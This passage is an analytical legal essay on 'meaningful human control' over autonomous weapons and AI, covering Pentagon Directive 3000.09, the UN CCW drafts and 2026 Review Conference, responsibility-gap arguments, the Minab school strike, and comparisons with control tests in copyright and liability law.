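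The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Paul Scharre, in a copy of the directive that the think tank CNAS (2023) published with comments, reads this as ruling out weapons with no limits of time and geography. Most weapons that choose their own targets also need approval from senior officials before development and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts some systems that defend bases and ships under an operator's supervision.

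"Appropriate" remains undefined, and the Pentagon can change the directive without asking Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. No new version had appeared by late September, according to the news agency Xinhua (2026), which relayed a Washington Post report.

### The UN text of December 2025

The CCW's expert group worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). According to its preface, no part of the text is agreed until governments have agreed on all of it.

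The draft characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A drone that finds and tracks a tank but waits for a person to fire is not a LAWS. A weapon that carries out all three tasks by itself is a LAWS even if an operator set the target parameters beforehand, or if it usually destroys empty vehicles.

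The most important prohibition bars the use of a lethal autonomous weapon system if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. A commander must know, for example, that the weapon will hit tanks, roughly where and when, and how much harm it may do to anyone nearby, but need not know which of twelve tanks it will hit. Legality depends on the place as well as the weapon, so a system that is lawful over open sea may be unlawful over a town.

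The draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use and effects of weapons that pass this test, and lists five measures states should take.

| Measure | What states should ensure | What the measure leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A. Chain of command | Responsible commanders, a person who assesses the legal obligations, and due regard for ethics | Whether the person assesses each strike or the whole mission |
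| B. Limits on scale | Users can anticipate and control the effects, with limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | How long, how large and how many |
| C. Fixed mission | The system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | What counts as significant |
| D. Deactivation | Someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys or disables itself | Whether anyone must be able to reach it after launch |
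| E. Perimeter and targets | The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects | Whether a bus that is carrying soldiers counts |

Measure C bears most directly on AI. A weapon that kept learning in flight might start to treat lorries as tanks because the two often drove together, without anyone approving the change. Measure D is weaker than it looks because the draft allows a timer instead of a communications link. Governments have a practical reason to accept timers, since enemies can jam links, but a timer cannot stop an attack if a school bus arrives before the time runs out.

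*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) describes observers' objections to the draft. Some wanted a ban on weapons that target people. Others noted that the draft dropped earlier wording on predictability and reliability and only recommended legal reviews, testing and training. Another clause let states keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair said he had borrowed it from the treaty on cluster munitions, and one participant replied that he had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

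### The final report of September 2026

By July 2026 the draft again required predictability and reliability, and added traceability and explainability. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL and helps victims of war, urged governments to keep these requirements and add two rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine might not recognise someone who is wounded or surrendering. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Other objects can change use, as when a bus that carries soldiers in the morning is back on its school run by the time the weapon finds it. The ICRC noted that earlier drafts had contained the restriction to military objects.

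The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September without the predictability requirement. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed through extensive deletions at the end of the talks. According to Yu (2026), *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, the changes came in the last 15 hours and removed the requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI was also removed. Xinhua adds that references to ethics were deleted, and that the two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting where smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

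The characterisation of the weapons also changed. A LAWS is now a set of weapons and other components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly effect without intervention by a human operator. On the day of adoption, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the chair said he understood the new wording to cover what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also said that the phrase "specific group of targets", which marks a boundary of the characterisation, means a group that the people planning the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the system only a category and the system decides which objects belong to that category, it is still a LAWS.

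In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that "operating together" may cover too much. Under the old wording, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. In a modern network, the sensor that finds a target, the computer that checks it and the launcher that fires may differ from one hour to the next. Sari doubts that anyone could list the parts of the weapon in advance, which is a problem for states that have to review its legality. The chair, however, thought the new wording meant the same as the old.

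### From "judgement and control" to "control and judgement"

The report also replaces "context-appropriate human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". "Human" naturally described both nouns in the old phrase but clearly describes only "judgement" in the new one.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final session, records the debate over the draft's wording. Israel welcomed the new wording because the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the system while it operates. Israel thinks people can exercise judgement earlier, through the weapon's design, its settings, mission planning and the decision to activate it. The British delegate said that human control is only one of the controls an armed force needs. Smith's concern for software that can veto a strike supports this view. Greece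 and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new one. Greece was satisfied that the draft made clear that humans exercise the control.

Bangladesh objected to a phrase in the draft that let people exercise control "directly or indirectly", because it feared that human involvement could become remote or procedural. Ireland wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered that this would amount to constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible when missiles arrive within seconds.

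Turkey then formally stated that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control. It added that the report creates no new obligations. Some of its concern is specific to Turkey, because it has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the detailed rules on precautions.

The ICRC agrees that the standard is not new but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. IHL already requires users to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of their weapons in each attack. The ICRC therefore regards the measures in the draft as the minimum for complying with existing law, which states cannot treat as optional. Canada said the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations.

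The ICRC's position is more convincing. If the law already requires a commander to limit a weapon's effects, a commander who sets no limit on where it flies or for how long will usually break the law. Turkey can fairly reply that a state may limit the effects in other ways, but the requirement to limit them would remain.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group recommended that the CCW's members endorse its work at their Review Conference in Geneva and decide there what to do next. Most of the states that had spoken up wanted to negotiate a treaty. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's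 text. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments not to adopt anything weaker than the draft. They adopted a weaker text, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) still called it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The United States and Russia argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report published in ThePrint in March. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the reasons Russia's delegate gave at a preparatory meeting. He said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does and that human control is important, but that each state should choose its own forms of control. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes to the report at the last minute, and warned that another round of discussion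 alone would settle nothing.

The conference opened on 16 November. Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account, though he works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a rulebook. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On the Wednesday, the ICRC appealed to states to act now (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

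The CCW decides by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that most others support. On the Friday night, the states that wanted a treaty repeatedly accepted weaker wording. "Protocol", the CCW's term for a binding annex, became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m., the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3.30 a.m. the proposal was to "elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions.

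The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The mandate does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but said it could be seen as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026.

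Løvold concludes that states will have to make binding rules outside the CCW. A group of governments did this in 1997, when they negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty because they were dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and they would probably not join one on autonomous weapons either.

### A loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Israel's Harpy, for example, dives at sources of radar signals. An officer might launch a munition that looks for mobile rocket launchers and has no video link.

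On the chair's reading, whether a weapon is a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) depends on how the operator describes the target. If she has photographed three launchers in a wood and the munition will attack only those, she has chosen a specific group of targets, and the weapon is probably not a LAWS. If she tells it to attack any launcher in the district, the weapon is a LAWS. Under Directive 3000.09, the district-wide version is also an autonomous weapon, and senior Pentagon officials would have had to approve it.

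Whether she controls the effects depends mostly on measure B. Suppose a civilian lorry that looks like a launcher enters the district about once every ten hours, at random times. The chance that at least one arrives within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/10), which is about 5 per cent for a half-hour search and 59 per cent for a nine-hour search. Doubling the search area would roughly double the traffic.

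The officer knows these figures, so she can anticipate the risk on both missions, but she has done little to limit it on the long one. A nine-hour search also fits poorly with Article 36's idea of an individual attack, because refugees may be on the district's roads a few hours after she assesses it. The short search over empty country is much easier to defend, even though the weapon and its instructions are identical.

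### A missile-defence system

The crew of a battery that shoots down incoming missiles has almost no time to think, which is why Singapore used air defence as its example. If meaningful human control required a considered decision about each interception, it would ban a weapon that protects civilians. Measure B suits such a battery well because the target is a military object, the battery guards a fixed area, and the crew can switch it off when no attack is likely. Directive 3000.09 exempts many such systems from senior review.

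An air-defence battery can mistake something else for a missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. This way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were in the air.

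The crews needed better control before the engagement, such as stricter criteria for classifying a target as a missile and safe corridors for aircraft. Asking them to think harder in the last few seconds could not have provided that control. The case also shows why the chair insisted on capability. A battery designed to destroy missiles can still kill a pilot, so it counts as a LAWS under the September report.

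### A targeting aid with human approval

A targeting aid recommends people or buildings to attack, and an officer approves each strike. Because a person intervenes, the system is not a LAWS under either UN text, and the measures in the table do not apply to it.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked as a militant, mostly to check that the target was a man. Its sources said the system was wrong in about one case in ten. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts verify targets independently. If the report is right, checking the target's sex would have caught only the mistakes in which the system had marked a woman.

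Article 36 had this kind of approval in mind when it wrote about the fire button, so its standard covers the case that the UN texts leave out. Oddly, the December draft asks states to prevent and mitigate automation bias only in the use of LAWS, where by definition nobody approves the individual target. Officers who approve a machine's recommendations one after another are much more likely to suffer from automation bias.

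International humanitarian law still applies to weapons that need an officer's approval to strike, and an officer who approves targets without checking may violate the duty to do everything feasible to verify them. But a government could avoid the special rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems by having an officer press a button to approve each strike, much as a bank might try to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having a clerk sign off on them. The Court of Justice prevented this in *SCHUFA* by looking at how strongly the bank's decision depended on the credit score. A treaty could do the same by covering any weapons system whose recommendations officers nearly always accept within seconds.

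### Control sought by contract

While governments argued over a treaty, the AI company Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems.

Courts have ruled differently on the two designations, which rest on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm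 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change a system during a war. But the argument is much stronger against a company that can alter a model remotely than against one that only wants a written promise, which leaves the commander in charge of every permitted use.

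Contracts are a poor substitute for law. They bind only the parties, outsiders can rarely enforce them, and the customer can move to a less demanding supplier. Their wording can also depend on rules that the customer writes. In 2026, OpenAI published a clause from its agreement with the Pentagon that bars the use of its system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement rather than "control", so it is unclear how much the clause prohibits. The directive is also under revision.

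### Is the phrase too vague?

Critics say that "meaningful human control" is too vague to guide anyone. A lieutenant, for example, cannot use it to decide whether nine hours is too long. Governments can endorse the phrase and still disagree about how it applies to loitering munitions, missile batteries and targeting aids. The American formula has the same weakness, since "appropriate" is no clearer than "meaningful".

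Panama answered in the final session that human control is neither new nor vague, because governments have discussed it in depth for more than ten years. This is not a strong reply, because the same discussions ended with Israel and the ICRC interpreting the new phrase differently and Turkey stating for the record that the phrase added nothing.

The law often uses vague standards. Negligence depends on "reasonable" care and proportionality on "excessive" harm, and people manage to follow both. However, judges have clarified reasonable care by applying it to the facts of thousands of cases. Few courts ever review an attack, so commanders have little case law to guide them. Vagueness is therefore a bigger problem in weapons law than in accident law.

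The best reply is that the phrase can state the purpose of a rule, while measures such as those in the December draft specify what soldiers must do. The ICRC notes that those measures set no thresholds for area or time, and argues that they are therefore flexible enough to be compulsory. That flexibility would also let a state comply by setting a perimeter the size of a province.

The CCW's 1996 rules on landmines already set exact limits. At least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Negotiators could write similar limits for autonomous weapons, such as a maximum search time after which a person has to look at the area again and renew the order. They would need several figures, because any single one would be too strict for a minefield at sea and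 too lax for a town. But an officer could follow such a rule without having to interpret "meaningful human control", and an inspector could check it in the weapon's software.

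## Responsibility for an unlawful attack

With a limit on search time, an officer would know before launch whether she may use a weapon. If the weapon then kills civilians, investigators have to decide who is responsible for the deaths, and they apply rules that define control differently. An officer can break a rule on use without committing a crime, for example by launching a nine-hour search over a district where nobody happens to drive past.

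In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) would require human control even over a weapon that complied perfectly with international humanitarian law. The law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not oblige them to, so a soldier may spare someone whom a machine would attack. Neither choice is unlawful, so their case for control does not depend on finding someone to blame.

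### Command responsibility

Commanders who order a war crime are responsible for the order. Command responsibility covers commanders who gave no such order but let their subordinates commit crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets these conditions for military commanders:

- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
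- The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.
- The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to.
- The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it for prosecution.

Judges define effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes. Rank alone does not prove it. The rule is aimed at commanders who have this ability and do not use it. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, over murders, rapes and looting by troops he had sent to the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to how hard it is to investigate troops in a foreign country from a distance.

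An autonomous weapon is not a subordinate under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. It has no guilty state of mind, so it commits no crime that its commander could answer for, and nobody can punish it or refer it to a prosecutor. A commander can switch it off, but Article 28 covers authority over people who might disobey.

The rule still covers the people who use the weapon. If a captain knowingly sends a loitering munition into a crowded market, the colonel who knew of the plan and did nothing may be liable for the captain's crime. But if the captain honestly believed that the market was empty, there may be no crime by a subordinate for which Article 28 could hold the colonel responsible. Shany and Shereshevsky list a 2020 article by Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias that proposes a form of commander liability for autonomous weapons. Prosecutors can already charge a commander directly for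 launching a weapon knowing that it would kill civilians, because the weapon is then only a means of committing the crime.

### When a state answers

A state that breaks international law must stop the breach and make reparation, whether or not any individual is guilty. The conduct must first count as the state's own, and for armed groups outside its forces this depends on the state's control over them.

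In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied a strict test, known as effective control, to Nicaragua's claim. It requires a state to control the particular operations. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in *Tadić* (1999), where it had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf, which would make the war international. It held that overall control of an organised armed group is enough. A state has overall control if it pays for and equips the group and also helps to plan or coordinate its military activity, even if it orders no particular operation. In 2007 the ICJ kept effective control as its test for attributing conduct to a state. It thought that overall control stretched the connection between the state and the conduct too far, but might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international.

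A government that gives rebels autonomous drones, trains them and helps plan their campaign probably has overall control of the group. Under the ICJ's test, however, it would be responsible for a strike on a village only if it had directed or enforced that operation. Even if the drones' software let the government call off any strike remotely, having that power without using it would probably not be enough.

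Neither test matters for a state's own armed forces, because they are organs of the state. The state is responsible for whatever they do in that capacity, even against orders. A Hague convention of 1907 made states responsible for all acts of people in their armed forces, and in 2005 the ICJ applied the principle to Uganda's soldiers in Congo. A government therefore cannot escape responsibility by saying that a weapon acted alone, because its soldiers launched it.

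This settles whose conduct it was, but not whether it was unlawful. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target, so a strike that goes wrong after proper checks may not break any rule.

### Programmers

Programmers decide how a weapon recognises a target, which its users usually cannot do. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), a chapter in a book on robots and criminal law, uses this to argue that programmers could be criminally responsible for deaths that self-driving cars or autonomous weapons cause. The main obstacle is causation, because long delays and other people's decisions separate the code from the death. The chapter proposes that programmers must have been able to understand and foresee the risk, and that the risk must fall within their "functional obligations", meaning the tasks they were supposed to do.

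On this view, programmers could be held responsible for a badly designed algorithm that mistakes a tractor for a tank. They would generally not be responsible for images that someone else mislabelled, an unforeseeable hacking attack, or a pedestrian who slips and falls in front of a self-driving car. With weapons, it may also be unclear who made the mistake, since few programmers know IHL and military lawyers would have to help them turn it into code.

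The argument from causal control links programmers to a death more convincingly than it proves their guilt. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and causal control does not show that programmers meant civilians to die or knew that civilians would. Many countries punish negligent killing on the roads, so a prosecutor would have an easier case against the programmer of a self-driving car. War crimes must also be linked to an armed conflict, and a programmer may have finished the code years before the war began.

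The chapter assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about the reliability of data and machine learning to have a duty to guard against such failures. That assumption weakens as more failures are published, because a programmer who reads that smoke and camouflage cause errors in a common type of image classifier can foresee that they will cause errors in other classifiers of that type.

### The responsibility-gap argument

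The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 article of that name. He starts from the premise that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can control it, meaning that they know how it will act and can influence what it does. A machine that learns in use follows rules that neither its maker nor its operator wrote or could predict, so neither is responsible for some of what it does. He concludes that, since society will not give such machines up, it will face harms for which nobody is responsible. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, adds that a machine weakens the causal link between a person's decision to kill and the killing when it weighs the options and chooses among them.

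Robert Sparrow, also a philosopher, applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, the candidates are its programmer, the commander and the machine.
3. The programmer is not responsible, because the machine's choices go beyond what the programmer decided and the programmer may have warned the army of this.
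4. The commander is not responsible, because the commander did not choose the target.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

The easiest part of Matthias's argument to attack is his account of control. Someone who fires a rifle into a wood full of walkers cannot predict whom the bullet will hit but is still to blame. Johannes Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues along these lines that commanders have enough control over the harm to be responsible for it, because they command the weapon's use. This reply fails if the weapon does a kind of harm nobody could have foreseen, so some gap in responsibility remains, but it is much smaller than the one Matthias described.

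His claim about learning also applies to fewer cases than he intended. Developers can freeze a model's weights before release, and the UN draft of December 2025 would have barred a weapon from significantly changing its own mission. A frozen model can still surprise its users when it encounters something new. For that case, Hua endorses military lawyer Alan Schuller's test of whether it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with IHL. An officer who launches a weapon without good reason to expect compliance is at fault at the moment of launch, whatever the weapon then does.

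Sparrow's list of candidates leaves out the officials who bought the weapon, the people who tested it and the state. He could answer that a state cannot go to prison and that dividing the blame among fifty people would deter none of them. He argues against blaming the commander partly by comparing the weapon to child soldiers, who make choices but are not fully responsible for them. The comparison also works against him, because most people blame the commander who sent the children into battle.

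The most fundamental objections are to the premise that someone must be responsible for every death. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare weapons to bridges. If officials set a justified tolerance for failure and engineers meet it, a rare collapse may be nobody's fault. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs argues that neither the consequences of a responsibility gap nor the ethics of war gives much reason for concern. John Danaher (2022) goes further and argues that such gaps can be welcome when they spare people the guilt of a tragic choice.

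Sparrow's best remaining argument is that an army able to blame massacres on its software would have less reason to prevent them. This argument does not depend on any theory of control, and it supports assigning responsibility in advance. Later writers have distinguished several kinds of responsibility gap, since a person may escape blame and still owe the victims an explanation.

### The school in Minab

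On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and the casualty monitor Airwars (2026) also counted at least 157. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that a Pentagon inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. His command received the inquiry's findings in April, according to a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT, but O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

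News reports agree that the target data were old. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) relays an account that Central Command officers prepared the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. According to a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the building was listed as a factory on the target list. The story describes satellite images showing separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017.

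Reports differ on why nobody caught the mistake. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note and the military's systems did not share data. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that staff had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, although the target-development platform displayed alerts. Both accounts could be true if they describe different people.

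The role of AI is also in dispute. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and selecting targets, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, though many officers presumably worked in parallel. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that ordinary human error probably caused the school strike, and that Anthropic's Claude helped to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision.

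IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased Pentagon review listed reliance on Maven as a contributing cause, alongside old intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he does not know whether Claude was used.

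If a person did approve the strike, Maven was a targeting aid, and the UN text on autonomous weapons would not apply. A criminal case against that person would depend on their state of mind. An officer who never saw the analyst's note was at most careless, while one who dismissed an alert knowingly took a risk. Even knowingly taking a risk might not be enough for a conviction under the Rome Statute, because the crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and an officer who thought the building was a factory did not intend to hit a school.

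The UN mission avoided this problem by relying on a different crime. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States "committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack". Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, says the mission based this on a reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. One difficulty is that an indiscriminate attack usually has no specific military target, while this missile apparently hit the building that planners had chosen. The mission's best answer is that planners who do not check what a building is have not really aimed at a military target. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

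Prosecutions look unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, although Iran could accept its jurisdiction over the strike. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none, reasoning that war crimes are normally intentional.

To convict a senior commander under Article 28, prosecutors would first have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, so every doubt about the approving officer's guilt would also weaken the case against the commander. They would then need evidence that the commander should have known of the crime, such as reports that staff routinely skipped alerts. The duty to refer crimes for prosecution would also matter, since Central Command has had the findings since April. Civilian leaders are harder to convict, because they must have known of the crimes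 or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Cutting civilian-harm staff would not by itself prove either.

A claim against the United States as a state requires much less proof. The forces were its own, so no control test applies, and Iran would not have to prove anyone's intent or Maven's exact role. It would have to show that further checks were feasible, which the satellite images make fairly easy. The obstacle is finding a court, because the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented. Iran sued there over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

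The case against Maven's programmers is the weakest on present evidence. A prosecutor would have to prove that a foreseeable defect in their work produced the recommendation and led to the strike. If old data produced the recommendation, the fault lies mainly with whoever maintained or used the data. If the software made alerts too easy to dismiss, the interface design contributed to the strike, but *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* places interfaces outside programmers' functional obligations. That exclusion is hard to defend for a programmer who wrote the button that dismisses the alert.

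Minab is a poor example of the gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe. No public report suggests that the software learned something unforeseeable. An official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers, which means many people had some chance to prevent the strike. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards. If the targeting platform recorded who saw each alert and what they did next, the Pentagon would have records that could show whether an officer missed a warning or overrode it.

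## The same cases under each test

The United States could be responsible for the Minab strike even if no officer committed a crime, because state responsibility depends on the state's conduct, not on an individual's guilt. Tests of control can agree or disagree in several ways that are easy to confuse.

### Three kinds of agreement

An employer's liability for its staff and a company's vicarious liability for infringing copies both depend on the power to supervise other people, whether or not anyone uses it. They share this requirement because judges developed the copyright rule from the employment rule.

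Sharing a name is weaker evidence that two tests are the same than giving the same results in the same cases. International lawyers use "effective control" both for commanders and for states that support rebels. A general who could stop a militia at any time but never gave it an order would have effective control of it. A government in the same position would not, because the International Court of Justice requires control over the particular operation.

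Different tests can also lead to the same result for different reasons. The U.S. Copyright Office, the Prague court and the Xinjiang court all deny copyright in a picture to someone who typed one short prompt. The Copyright Office does so because the system determined the expression, the Prague court because the claimant had no proof that he had written the prompt, and the Xinjiang court because the user had only clicked once. They might disagree about a user who wrote forty precise terms and saved every version.

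Finally, different verdicts on the same case can both be correct because they concern different questions. For example, a user may own no copyright in a picture but infringe someone else's by publishing it. This is the most common pattern among tests of control. The verdicts seem contradictory only if one assumes that "Did she control the output?" has one answer for all purposes.

### The tests side by side

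The main tests give these answers to the five questions about control:

| Test | What someone must control | Who | When | Power or use | Effect of unpredictability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorship (U.S. Copyright Office) | Expression in the output | The person claiming copyright | While making the work | Use | Weakens the claim |
| Computer-generated works (UK) | Arrangements for making the work | Whoever made them | Before and during creation | Use | None |
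| Direct infringement (US) | The act of copying | The user or the company running the system | At the moment of copying | Use | No excuse |
| Vicarious infringement (US) | Other people's infringement | A company that profits from it | While it continues | Power is enough | No excuse |
| Product liability (EU) | The product and its updates | The manufacturer | Until it can no longer change the product | Power is enough | No excuse, unless nobody could have discovered the defect |
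| Employer's liability | How staff do their work | The employer | During the work | Power is enough | No excuse |
| Professional negligence | The advice, document or treatment | The professional who adopts it | Before adopting it | Use | Calls for more care |
| Automated decisions (GDPR) | The final decision | A reviewer able to change it | After the output | Use | None |
| Attacks with autonomous weapons (IHL) | The effects of the attack | Commanders and operators | Before launch, and later if they can still act | Use | Can make the attack unlawful |
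| Command responsibility | Subordinates | Their commander | Before and after the crime | Power creates a duty to use it | Matters through what the commander should have known |
| State responsibility for armed groups (ICJ) | The particular operation | The state | During the operation | Use | None |

Some entries are contested. For example, governments still disagree about whether people must be able to act on their judgement after launching an autonomous weapon.

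In three rows, power alone is enough, and the party that has it is usually a business earning money from the activity. US securities law fits this pattern. Smith reports that Congress deliberately left "control" undefined, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission later adopted a broad definition based on possessing power, whether or not anyone exercises it. An investor who could dictate a company's decisions therefore cannot avoid the rules by not using that power.

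### An illustrator and 300 prompts

An illustrator makes a magazine cover of a night market, using an image service that runs on its developer's servers. She writes 300 prompts, each of which changes one thing, such as the colour of a lantern or the angle of a roof, and the tool keeps the rest of the picture. She does no retouching by hand, and the magazine prints the cover under her name.

The U.S. Copyright Office would probably refuse registration because she contributed only prompts. She would have a good argument on review, because this tool keeps her earlier choices. *Allen v. Perlmutter* might eventually help her, though the tool in that case was much cruder. The court had not ruled when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case on 7 July. A Chinese court would probably recognise her as the author if she kept her prompts and settings, and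 an EU court would look for the features she had fixed.

Japan's guidelines on the question, as the U.S. Copyright Office summarises them, list the amount and content of the instructions, the number of attempts, the user's selection among outputs, and any later human additions. Making many attempts does not count by itself, but studying each result and revising the instructions accordingly can. Under this approach, her 300 prompts are useful evidence, but regenerating the output 300 times from the same prompt would not be.

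In the United Kingdom she could fall back on section 9(3), but her claim would be less secure than that of someone who runs an open model at home, because the developer ran the servers and might argue that it made some of the necessary arrangements.

Suppose one of the market stalls displays a toy that closely copies a famous cartoon character. She and the magazine infringe by publishing the picture, regardless of her part in creating the toy. The developer could have blocked the output, so it may be vicariously liable, but only if it had a direct financial interest in the infringement. If she promised the magazine that nobody else had rights in the picture, she has also broken her contract.

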